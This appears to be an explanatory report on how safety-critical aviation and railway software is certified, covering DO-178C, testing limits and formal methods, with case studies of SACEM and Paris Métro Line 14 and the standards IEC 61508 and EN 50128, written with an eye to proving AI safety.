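# Safety certification and formal verification in aviation, rail and AI

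## How critical software is certified, and what formal verification adds

Safety certification is a public authority's formal acceptance that a product may enter service. The authority sets rules and judges the developer's evidence against them, but does not normally design or test the product itself. For an aircraft's flight controls or a railway's automatic train control, much of that evidence concerns software, and most of the software evidence comes from people reading documents and from running the program on chosen inputs. Formal verification provides another kind of evidence, a mathematical proof or an exhaustive analysis by a tool that shows a system meets a precisely stated property.

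Since the 1980s, a few aviation and railway developers have formally verified software that went into service, most of it in France. Their experience is relevant to the current debate about AI because some researchers want developers to prove safety properties of AI systems, though unproved systems are cheaper to build. It is not obvious why the aviation and railway developers used formal verification. They may have been responding to certification rules, a powerful customer's demands, or the cost of testing.

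### From hazard to grade

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of civil aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. The manufacturer applies for certification and must show that the aircraft complies with the requirements. Arrangements for railways differ by country and by kind of railway, but usually a national safety authority authorises the system after an assessor independent of the developer has judged the supplier's evidence.

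The analysis starts with the aircraft and reaches the software later. Engineers list the "failure conditions" that a function could cause, such as the loss of all pitch control, and classify each by its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, sets a maximum acceptable frequency for each class. The software levels in the last column come from DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software.

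| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable frequency per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin, a little more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
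| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The FAA first assigned numbers to these classes in 1982, and it still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The frequencies and the software levels are less closely related than they appear in the table. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure. A programming mistake is present from the start and has an effect when particular inputs trigger it, so the FAA separates errors from failures and deals with errors through "development assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The worse the possible effect, the more rigorous the work. Airbus once objected to a draft European rule because an assurance level is not a safety objective. EASA partially accepted the comment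 and explained that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, for example Level A. A program's level is therefore based on how the developer built and checked it, not on a measured failure rate.

Railway engineers also base development requirements on a hazard analysis. The analysis gives a tolerable rate for each dangerous failure, that rate determines a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and the SIL determines which development techniques the standards call for.

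In aviation, the software's level determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy and how strict the checks are. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the applicant explains at the start how it will meet every objective for that level, submits a defined set of records, and provides any others on request.

### One requirement, followed down

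DO-178C assumes a chain of increasingly detailed documents, though it does not prescribe a way of developing software. An invented requirement for a thrust reverser, the device that redirects engine thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing, shows how the chain works.

- **System requirement.** The reversers must not deploy in flight.
- **High-level requirement.** The software shall permit deployment only when both main landing gears have carried load for five consecutive computing cycles.
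- **Low-level requirement.** If both load signals are true, add one to a counter, stopping at five; otherwise set the counter to zero. Return "true" exactly when the counter stands at five.
- **Source code.** A few lines in a language such as C.
- **Executable code.** The machine instructions that a compiler produces for the flight computer.

Reviews cover the upper part of the chain. Engineers compare each document with the one above it to check that it complies and is consistent, and that every item traces back to a requirement. A good reviewer would question the high-level requirement given above, because an aircraft landing in a crosswind often touches down on one side first, and the software would then withhold reverse thrust when the pilot wants it. Testing the code against that requirement can't reveal the problem, since the code would be doing what the requirement states.

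Tests cover the lower part. A unit test runs one function alone against its low-level requirement. For example, the tester sets the counter to four and both signals to true and expects "true", then changes the left signal to false and expects "false". An integration test runs the assembled program, ideally on the real flight computer, against the high-level requirements. The tester feeds in landing-gear signals, checks that permission arrives on the fifth cycle, and tries abnormal inputs such as a flickering sensor.

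A tool then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. The weakest measure counts the statements that have run. A stronger one requires each decision to have come out both true and false. The measure for Level A, called modified condition/decision coverage, requires each condition inside a decision to have changed the outcome on its own. For the decision "left signal and right signal", that takes three cases: both true, only the left false, and only the right false. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. Coverage cannot detect something the programmer left out, so a program with no check for a broken sensor can still score 100%.

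Verification and validation take more than half the cost of developing critical software, according to *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012), a survey from the French aerospace research centre Onera. Even then, tests usually cover only a sample of the possible inputs. A tester could try all 24 combinations of inputs and counter values for the invented function, but a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take nearly 600,000 years to test at a million per second.

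### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

An authority cannot ignore the process and require a measured failure rate instead, because the testing would take too long. If a program fails at a constant average rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester must run the program without failure for long enough that a program with λ = 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5% chance of surviving. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 with λ = 10⁻⁹ gives t ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine.

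The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the exponential model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected time to see one failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000. Budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies of such a system.

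Butler and Finelli also ruled out two obvious ways around the testing problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. When they did this for six experimental programs, they found that the last bug they needed to fix would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version errs once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will be wrong together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, coincident errors were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Confirming independence at the level an aircraft needs would take as much testing as demonstrating the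 software's reliability directly.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t + t₀), so it has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. To expect a median of 10⁹ further hours, the observer must already have seen 10⁹ hours without failure. Anyone who claims that figure after much less testing is in effect relying on confidence from another source. A good track record does not provide enough confidence. By their formula, even if all ten previous projects using the same method succeeded, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next will fall short.

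The 10⁻⁹ target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. But testing cannot show that a system meets the target, and regulators have known this for decades. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner to depend on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation* reports that the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

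### Three families of formal verification

Formal verification checks whether a program, or a model of it, satisfies a given property in all cases. It does not produce a failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that software by itself is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and a proof addresses that question. They also maintain that no experiment could show proved software to be better than redundant software at the 10⁻⁹ level, so the case for proof at that level rests on reasoning.

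No automatic tool can settle every question about every program, so each family of methods has limitations. Cousot (2010) lists them, but has a stake in the comparison, having invented the third family below with Radhia Cousot.

In **deductive proof**, an engineer writes down what a function may assume and what it must deliver, and a tool turns these into proof obligations, mathematical statements that must all be proved. For example, the proof can show that for any two load signals and any starting counter from zero to five, the reverser function returns "true" exactly when both signals are true and the counter began at four or five. The drawback is the labour involved, since people often have to guide the prover.

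**Model checking.** A tool explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach. For example, a model with two true/false signals, a six-valued counter and an on/off command has at most 48 states, and the command is never on while a signal is false in any state the model can reach. One drawback is that the number of states grows quickly, since ten more such counters would multiply the 48 by about 60 million. Another is that the model may differ from the program.

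In **abstract interpretation**, a tool runs through the code with ranges of values instead of single values. For example, it can show that a counter always lies between zero and five, so it never overflows the byte that holds it. This works automatically on large programs, but the approximation causes false alarms. If a and b each range from zero to five, the tool may warn that 1/(a − b) could divide by zero even where the code keeps a and b different.

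The three families suit different jobs within one project. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied all three to the same two-channel flight guidance system to show what evidence each could provide to a certifier, though they did not attempt a complete certification.

All of these methods rely on things they do not prove, and these matter more for certification than the differences between the methods. One is the specification. Even a perfect proof that the reverser function meets its specification would not solve the crosswind problem. The proofs also depend on assumptions that other code never pushes the counter outside zero to five, that a "true" signal means weight on the wheel, and, when the proof concerns source code, that the compiler has translated it faithfully. The hardware is outside the proof as well, so a processor fault or a corroded sensor can defeat a program with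 no errors.

Littlewood and Strigini recognised that proofs can contain mistakes, but expected better techniques to reduce that risk greatly. They considered the gap between the formal description and the real world a more fundamental problem. A bridge designer can add extra steel to allow for what the model misses, but software has no clear equivalent. In 1993 they accepted that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that no problem yet qualified. Even Wiels and colleagues, who promote formal methods, do not expect them to replace all tests.

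### Permitting, recommending and requiring

Rules can create demand for proof in three ways, with very different force.

An authority can permit formal verification as evidence, as aviation regulators do. American law requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, a rule the FAA revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), but it does not prescribe how to show this. EASA likewise accepts DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods as one means of compliance, "but not the only means", and an applicant may propose another that is equally safe. Even where proof is permitted, it is worth buying only if the authority grants certification credit, which means agreeing that the proof satisfies a particular objective. The developer can then drop the matching test instead of paying for both.

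IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronics, grades the techniques it recommends, and a developer who skips a "highly recommended" one has to justify the omission. This puts some pressure on developers, but not always toward suitable techniques. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although it also describes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

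A law, standard or contract can require formal proof of a stated property and accept no other evidence. If the rule is enforced and exemptions are rare, every supplier has to pay for the proof, and none can undercut the others by only testing its software.

The wording of the certification rule alone does not show whether a developer had to use formal proof. A railway operator can require by contract a method that the authority only permits, and the supplier then has no more choice than if the law required it. If a system could have entered service on tests and reviews alone, the rule did not require the proof, and the developer did it because of the customer or the budget.

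## Paris: formal verification on RER line A and driverless Métro Line 14

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris métro, needed to run more trains on RER line A, its most crowded line. In the early 1980s, drivers on the line followed trackside signals that kept trains at least two and a half minutes apart. To cut the interval to two minutes, RATP commissioned a computer system called SACEM, a French acronym for an aid to driving, operation and maintenance. The shorter interval allowed 25% more trains an hour, so RATP did not have to build another line.

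GEC Alsthom, Matra Transport and CSEE together built SACEM, the first system to give software a safety-critical role on a French railway. A computer on each train calculates the train's position from the rotation of its wheels, receives messages about the track ahead, and applies the emergency brake if the train's speed goes above a safety curve.

RATP dates the start of the work to 1977, but Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), who interviewed GEC Alsthom and RATP in April 1992 for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, report that the project got seriously under way only in 1982. SACEM entered service in August 1988 with the old interval between trains, which fell to two minutes in May 1989.

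### One processor and one program

A computer that controls a train's brakes must handle hardware faults, such as a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. One common protection is to run the software on two computers and stop the train if the results differ. The SACEM consortium used a single processor and built the check into the data, a technique called the coded processor.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the program multiplies every number by 1,009 before storing it, so a speed of 20 becomes 20,180 and an increase of 5 becomes 5,045. Their sum, 25,225, is 25 × 1,009, and a correct addition always gives a multiple of 1,009. If one bit flips, the stored number changes by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 1,009, so the result fails the check and the train brakes. The real codes are more elaborate and also detect when the program uses a value from another variable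 or an earlier computing cycle.

The check detects errors in how the processor executes the program, but not errors in the program itself. If a programmer adds a distance that should be subtracted, the processor executes the wrong instruction correctly and the answer is still a multiple of 1,009. Two separately written programs might disagree and so reveal the mistake, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programmers often fail on the same cases. SACEM had only one program, so any design fault in it could affect braking.

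### Proof after the program was written

Pierre Chapront, a deputy technical director at GEC Alsthom, told Craigen and colleagues that it was his decision to use a formal method. The technology was new, the amount of software worried him, and he thought exhaustive testing was impossible. Around 1980 he came across the work of the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had devised an early form of deductive proof based on assertions about what holds before and after each procedure runs. GEC Alsthom's engineers wrote these assertions by hand and later built a small tool to help. They discovered bugs this way, some of them safety-critical, but found the method very cumbersome.

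Bonvoisin (2016), head of RATP's reliability and safety division, starts the story at a different point in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*. By his account, test-based validation had already finished when on-site trials showed unsafe behaviour, and a few software experts then used formal proof to fix bugs that the tests had missed.

The two accounts are compatible. The supplier had proved its procedures one at a time, and it ended up with three sets of proved software without knowing whether they were consistent with one another. Nor did the proofs reach up to the top-level requirements. RATP therefore wanted to "validate the validation". A team of ten, some of them from RATP and from the national railway SNCF, worked from both ends:

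- From the top, they wrote a formal specification of the system and refined it step by step, following the existing design, until it became too detailed to handle.
- From the bottom, they took the Hoare assertions at the head of each procedure and generalised them upwards.

They compared the two where they met. Jean-Raymond Abrial, the French computer scientist who invented the B method, was among the experts on the project.

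Craigen and colleagues report that this exercise turned up 15 to 20 differences. RATP gives a similar figure, but for unsafe scenarios. According to a slide presentation by Bonvoisin, also titled *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, the team found about 20 and corrected them before SACEM entered service. This is strong evidence for formal methods, because the same software had already been through a large test programme based on 600 operational scenarios that RATP had worked out. It isn't a controlled comparison, though. Ten capable people rebuilding the specification from scratch might have found some of the unsafe scenarios without any mathematics, and nobody tested this.

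The sources disagree about how much software the team checked. Bonvoisin's slides give over 60,000 lines of Modula-2 code for the application. Craigen and colleagues count 15,000 lines in all the SACEM software, of which 9,000 were safety-critical and verified. Neither source explains its count. The lower figures come from interviews closer to the event, so they are safer for estimating how much effort the proof took.

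Formal methods took 120,000 hours of work on RER line A, or about 13 hours for each verified line of code, according to Craigen and colleagues. Proof and respecification took 54% of the validation effort, and testing took the rest. The supplier still did all the tests, so it saved nothing on testing. GEC Alsthom's staff nevertheless believed that formal methods had not raised the total cost, but they had no figures to support this.

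RATP both commissioned trains and was responsible for certifying their safety. SACEM had no precedent, so a special ten-person committee from RATP, SNCF, the French civil aviation authority and universities considered whether to accept it. No rule required the committee to ask for proof, and RATP and the supplier worked out together what would be convincing.

### The Line 14 contract

RATP was somewhat sceptical of formal methods when the SACEM project began, but afterwards described the project as eye-opening. Its next large project was Line 14, then called Météor, a new métro line whose trains could run without drivers. RATP required formal methods for the safety-critical software in its call for tenders, and in 1992 it chose Matra Transport, one of the three SACEM partners and now part of Siemens.

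It is unclear when RATP began to require the B method in particular. Bonvoisin writes that RATP imposed it on Matra in 1995, but in 1994 Matra was already tracking how many of its proof obligations the B tool could handle, so the work can hardly have started in 1995. RATP probably asked for formal methods in general at the tender stage and settled on B later.

From 1993 RATP also funded the development of Atelier B, an industrial toolkit for the method. According to Lecomte (2021), in *The Big Picture*, this was a five-year programme worth €3 million, shared with SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS, and it strengthened a prototype that the company now called Alstom had written. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B today. He adds a motive missing from RATP's own accounts, that it wanted to avoid the budget and schedule problems of Lyon, which began automating its métro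 Line D in 1979 and finished only in 1992.

On Line 14 the demand for proof came from the customer's contract. RATP wrote its tender before the railway software standard that highly recommends formal methods came out in 2001, and before France introduced its present authorisation regime for urban railways, with a compulsory independent assessor, in 2002. RATP may not have been acting purely as a customer, though. A private buyer who asks for proof can't also decide whether the product is safe enough to run. RATP had a large say in both, and a bidder would have had little reason to think the requirement was negotiable.

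Some suppliers were using B without such a contract. Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024) gives the usual account, that Line 14 was the first industrial use of the method, but Craigen and colleagues found an earlier one. By March 1992 GEC Alsthom had a prototype train-protection system running in Calcutta, whose software it had specified, refined and proved entirely in B. The company had also tried B on KVS, a speed-control system for SNCF. It thought the method cost-effective because the software was easier to validate, and it saw proof as a selling point abroad. On KVS, however, it gave up part of the proof to meet its deadlines. It could do this because it was using proof by choice, whereas Matra could not easily have done so on Line 14.

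### What the software had to do

Conventional railways divide the track into blocks and let only one train into a block at a time. Sensors detect whether a block is occupied. Shorter blocks allow more trains, but each block needs equipment, which limits how short blocks can be in practice. Line 14 avoids this limit by dividing the physical blocks into smaller "virtual blocks". In every cycle, a trackside computer calculates which virtual blocks are occupied, using the sensors, the trains' reported positions, their speeds and the result of the previous cycle.

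From this map the computer gives each automatic train a "target", a point on the line that the on-board computer must not let the train pass. Line 14 also had to accept trains with drivers and without the new equipment, which do not report their position. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes the system from RATP's side. The separation between trains therefore depends on a calculation as well as on sensors, and an error in the calculation could cause a collision.

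### The B method on a small example

In the B method, engineers write a mathematical model of what the software must do and turn it into a program in stages, proving at each stage that they have kept to the model. The article *Formal Methods* compares such models to an engineer's blueprints, which start general and leave some choices to later, more detailed drawings. The method aims to prevent errors, whereas testing looks for them once the software exists. The invented example below, which is far simpler than anything on Line 14, concerns a train that may advance only up to its movement limit.

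**The abstract model.** Let p be the train's position and m its limit, both in whole metres along a single track. The engineer first writes an invariant, a statement that must hold at the end of every cycle:

p ≤ m

The next step is to define an operation that lets the train move, in one cycle, to any new position p′ with p ≤ p′ ≤ m. The operation does not specify how far the train goes. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues point out in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that real projects also keep the specification loose, because if it were a copy of the code, the proof would only compare the code with itself.

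**The proof obligation.** A tool reads the model and generates the statements that need proof. For this operation it must be true, for all whole numbers p, m and p′, that:

if p ≤ m and p ≤ p′ and p′ ≤ m, then p′ ≤ m

The conclusion is one of the assumptions, so a prover disposes of it at once. A second operation gives more trouble. Suppose the trackside computer sends a new limit n, and the engineer simply lets m become n. Now the obligation is:

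if p ≤ m, then p ≤ n

This obligation is false, because a train at 500 metres with a limit of 600 may receive a new limit of 400. The prover gets stuck, and the engineer has to work out what should happen. Refusing any limit behind the train would make the obligation easy to prove, but the trackside computer might have pulled the limit back because a set of points had failed. The train should then brake hard, even though it is already past the new limit, so the invariant is too simple and the engineer has to rewrite it. The SACEM engineers had met the same kind of problem, since their hardest specifications were for "degraded modes", when part of the system has failed.

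**Refinement.** The engineer now moves closer to a program. Suppose it is more convenient to store the remaining distance r than the limit m. The engineer states how they are related, r = m − p, and writes the algorithm. In each cycle the program receives s, the distance that the train would cover. If s ≤ r, the train moves, so p becomes p + s and r becomes r − s. Otherwise it stays where it is. (Real trains can't stop dead, so real software also has to calculate a braking distance from the speed and the slope.)

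For the case where the train moves, the proof obligation is that the new position is one the abstract model allowed and that the relation between r and m still holds:

if p ≤ m and r = m − p and 0 ≤ s ≤ r, then p ≤ p + s ≤ m and r − s = m − (p + s)

Because s is not negative, p ≤ p + s. Because s ≤ r and r = m − p, it follows that s ≤ m − p, and so p + s ≤ m. Subtracting s from both sides of r = m − p gives the last equation, r − s = m − (p + s). If the train stays put, its new position is p, and p ≤ m by the invariant.

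Now suppose the programmer mistakenly writes s ≤ r + 1. The obligation becomes false, because a train at its limit (r = 0) could move one metre past it (s = 1). A unit test with 100 metres left would pass. A good tester would also try the boundary and catch the mistake, but the proof covers the boundary even if nobody thinks to test it.

Engineers repeat the refinement until the model contains only constructions that a computer can execute directly, a subset of the B language called B0. A translator then converts the B0 model into a conventional language, which on Line 14 was Ada. The proof doesn't cover this step, so a translator error could produce code that doesn't match the proven model. Matra used two independently written translators, so that an error in one would show up as a difference between their outputs unless the other contained the same error.

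### What Matra produced

The supplier's own paper, by Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, describes an architecture that combines B with the coded processor. Proof dealt with the design faults that the processor could not detect, and the processor dealt with the hardware faults that lay outside the proof. Software for the line, for the track sections and for the trains came to 1,150 B components. These are the main figures:

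| Line 14 safety-critical software | |
|---|---|
| Lines of B | about 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada translated from B | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Proved automatically with the customised tool | about 92% |
| Proved interactively | 2,254 |
| Time spent on interactive proof | 7.1 person-months |

The last figure, about 86,000 lines of Ada, comes from Mentré's 2014 mailing-list post *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, which cites a conference paper by Abrial. RATP's slides give 150,000 lines. Boulanger and Gallardo's count explains the difference, because their 150,000 lines include data as well as the code translated from B. The remaining 64,000 or so lines are data describing things like track layout and train characteristics, and were not produced by B refinement.

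Matra dropped unit and integration tests for the Line 14 software and kept functional tests, which run the finished program against its requirements. This was the main economic difference from SACEM, where proof was done in addition to every test. RATP's account confirms the change. In aviation terms, RATP gave Matra certification credit for the proof, so savings on testing could begin to cover the proof's cost.

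It is harder to say whether B did pay for itself. The 7.1 person-months are remarkably few for 86,000 lines of Ada, but they cover only the time people spent guiding the prover. They exclude the much larger job of writing and rewriting the B models, the checking of mathematical rules that engineers added to the tool, and the toolkit, which RATP, SNCF and INRETS paid for. Matra said it was convinced that B was worth using on large projects, and its continued use of B is some evidence for that. But Matra was judging its own work, and it would have had little reason to publicise a loss on B under this contract.

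### Making the prover good enough

When Matra started, the prover was too weak for the project. It proved about 35% of the proof obligations automatically in 1994 and about 80% by 1997. RATP and its partners funded the improvements, which drew on the large stock of real obligations from Matra's project. Matra then customised the tool to its own software and reached 92%.

If the prover had handled only 35% of the 27,800 obligations automatically, people would have had to prove about 18,000. At 80%, they would have had to prove about 5,600, and Matra's engineers ended up with 2,254. Those took 7.1 person-months, or about 15 proofs per working day. At the same pace, 18,000 proofs would have taken nearly five person-years. This comparison probably overstates the saving, because many of the obligations that a weak prover leaves behind are easy for a person. Still, a team facing 18,000 manual proofs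 on a contract with a fixed opening date might well have asked to go back to unit tests.

Matra customised the prover by adding rules. A prover combines known mathematical facts and stops when it lacks one it needs. An engineer can then supply the missing fact, for example that a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c, and the tool will use it wherever it applies. A false rule could make the prover accept an obligation that isn't true. For example, the plausible rule "if a ≤ b then a × c ≤ b × c" fails when c is negative. Matra therefore had to validate the rules it had added, and it found errors in some of them, so the proofs for Line 14 depended partly on people checking the rules correctly.

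Later projects also required manual proof. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical on-board train-protection program for which engineers added 3,000 rules. Atelier B could prove 85% of them automatically, and people had to prove the remaining 450 or so. They also mention that Atelier B itself had not been formally developed.

### RATP's own check

RATP's policy was to validate safety software a second time, with different methods from the supplier's, so it did not rely on Matra's proofs alone. For Line 14, its engineers read the specifications, listed the properties that each safety function must have, and built 23 models of those functions as state machines in a tool called ASA+. Using the models, they derived and ran more than 5,000 tests on a bench that connected the real equipment to a simulated railway, and compared the equipment's output with the models'.

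A B proof could not establish all of the properties. Later slides by Boulanger, also titled *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, include the requirement that the train positions calculated by the trackside computer agree with the trains' real positions. In the small example above, p is a number in the computer's memory. The proof shows that p never exceeds m, but not that p matches the train's real position, which could be ten metres further on if a wheel has slipped.

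Matra's main claim is that nobody found a bug in the proved software in later testing or early service. Lecomte and colleagues repeat it, reporting no bugs in functional validation, integration validation, on-site tests, or operation since October 1998. But Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP's validation produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. They write that the developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the last release, which implies that some of the 110 were safety-critical.

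These statements can be reconciled only by narrowing the claim. RATP worked in parallel with Matra's development and counted anomalies over three versions in three applications, so it may have caught many of them before the proofs were complete. It also counted faults in the software as a whole. If Matra's engineers faithfully translated a mistaken requirement into B, the proof would succeed and RATP would record an anomaly, but Matra could still say that the proof had missed no bug. Boulanger and Gallardo do not classify the 110 anomalies, so there is no way to tell how many each explanation accounts for.

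The claim that the code did what the B model prescribed seems well supported, but the evidence does not show that the software was faultless once it had been proved. Claude Hennebert of RATP was about right when saying in April 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time", a remark reprinted in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

Matra had proved the code on the assumption that the track data had certain properties, for example that the sections of track join up correctly along the line, so someone also had to show that the real data had them. RATP's engineers took the data that Matra's tool had generated, ran the process backwards to reconstruct the description of the line, and compared the result with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo say this alone exposed "a great many errors". A second tool checked the safety properties directly and found real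 problems, as well as some acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

Lecomte gives an example of a system-level error from another project. Engineers rebuilt an old hard-wired train-protection system as a program and proved all of it, but the train could not stop accurately at stations because they had proved the program against the wrong specification. He attributes Météor's success largely to the work done at the system level. The 400 criticisms of the specifications suggest that he is right, since people found those problems by reading and modelling, outside the B proof.

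### The record since 1998

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations and 19 trains, which could run 85 seconds apart in automatic mode. According to Boulanger's slides, it has run without problems since. Lecomte reported that the train-protection software was still at version 1.0 in 2010, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed any modification. These accounts are consistent, but they come from an operator and a tool vendor, which both have reasons to be proud of the project. The sources contain no reports of an accident or dangerous failure traced to the software.

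The Line 14 software went 18 years without a correction, which is a long time for software but short compared with the targets for critical systems. If all 19 trains had run 20 hours a day from 1998 to 2016, they would have accumulated about 2.5 million train-hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew only this record would see a 50% chance of another 2.5 million hours without failure, about 1/400 of the billion hours in their example. Anyone who believes the software is safer than that has to rely on the proofs, the coded processor, RATP's checks and the assumption that the specification was right.

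Bonvoisin also reports no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of SACEM's operation, although engineers wrote its software conventionally and verified it afterwards. The two Paris systems are decent evidence that formal methods, combined with heavy testing and an exacting customer, produce very good software. They can't show whether building software in B from the start makes it safer than proving it later, or how well either line would have done with testing alone.

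When Line 14 was extended in June 2024, CLEARSY announced "over 25 years of reliability" and said that the train-control software, "initially developed" in B, continues to keep the line safe. This wording does not make clear how much of the 1998 program still runs. Matra had separated the code from the track data to keep the code generic, so some extensions should require only new data. RATP said in 2016 that nobody had ever modified the software, but CLEARSY does not repeat that claim for the longer line.

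## What IEC 61508 and the European railway standards ask for

RATP wrote the tender for Line 14 nearly a decade before the European railway software standard came out. Suppliers now work under that standard or its successor, which lists formal proof as "highly recommended" at the two strictest safety levels. A supplier can still meet the standard at its strictest level without proving anything, although vendors of formal verification tools often describe proof as an obligation. Certification rules therefore don't guarantee demand for proof without customers like RATP.

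### Failure rates in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508. Industry committees base their own standards on it, and engineers can apply it directly in industries that have none.

IEC 61508 defines each safety integrity level (SIL) by a range of failure probabilities or failure rates, depending on how often the system acts. A valve that shuts off gas after a leak may act once in several years, so its SIL is set by the probability that it fails when needed. A system that supervises a train's speed acts all the time, so its SIL is set by its failure rate per hour.

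| SIL | Rarely used function: average probability of failure when needed | Frequently or continuously used function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the scale. Showing with 95% confidence that the gas valve's controller meets the upper limit for SIL 4 takes about 30,000 realistic demands in a row without a failure, which an automated test bench might manage. For the speed supervision, it takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Even SIL 1 takes 34 years. The "highly recommended" rating for statistical testing at SIL 4 is therefore easier to defend for the valve than for the train.

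These rates apply to a complete safety function, including its sensors, electronics and software. For design mistakes, IEC 61508 relies instead on lists of techniques, with a recommendation level for each technique at each SIL. In the list for checking code, formal proof has no recommendation at SIL 1, is recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and is highly recommended at SIL 4. Testing is highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards, as is static analysis, in which a tool or a reviewer examines the code without running it.

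*Safety Standards' Recomendations*, a university lecture slide, notes that the draft of IEC 61508, then numbered IEC 1508, already included the mark for proof.

### What counts as a formal method

It is less clear what a developer must do to satisfy that line of the list. A companion specification, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), explains that "formal methods" in the standard means mathematical and logical techniques for specifying, assessing, designing and verifying software. This definition is broad enough that one supplier could prove every function in a program, another could model-check a single communication protocol and test the rest, and both could claim to have used formal methods.

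The book chapter *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* ("software guidelines for IEC 61508") proposed adding a commentary to each label in the lists, from a paragraph for simple techniques to a short essay for formal methods. The reason given was that industry wanted guidance that the national committees did not offer, so engineers got it from commercial training courses.

*Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) identified a more serious gap in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which did not require anyone to check the requirements for consistency or completeness. Most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements. The paper proposed adding clauses to require these checks, together with a technical specification showing how to do them with formal methods and existing tools.

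The 2024 specification looks like a partial answer. It is aimed at developers who start from a formal specification of the safety requirements, and it covers the steps from there through design and source code to the compiled program. Its central idea is the "assurance point", which is a pair of items from the development, such as a specification and a design, together with a property connecting them that someone could prove mathematically. It also warns that software developed with the methods recommended in IEC 61508 can still fail at run time. It presents using "some or all" of the assurance points as a way to raise confidence, so it adds no obligation to prove anything.

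The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is due for replacement. The IEC sent a draft of the new software part to its national committees for a vote in February 2025 and registered the final text on 1 June 2026. The last vote closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication early in 2027 (*Standards Development*).

According to IEC's summary of changes in the third edition (2026), the new software part "clarifies" the requirements for formal methods in every phase of development and refers readers to the 2024 specification. The summary lists no stricter mark for proof. The new edition also separates the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that software achieves, meaning how much confidence the developer's precautions against design mistakes deserve. This makes it harder to misread "SIL 4 software" as software with a measured failure rate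 of 10⁻⁹.

### From EN 50128 to EN 50716

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, adapted the approach of IEC 61508 for railways. Its EN 50128 covered software for signalling and train control. The catalogue in *Railway Applications* (2023), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists a 2011 edition, a correction in 2014 and two amendments in 2020. A separate standard for software on board trains, EN 50657, followed in 2017.

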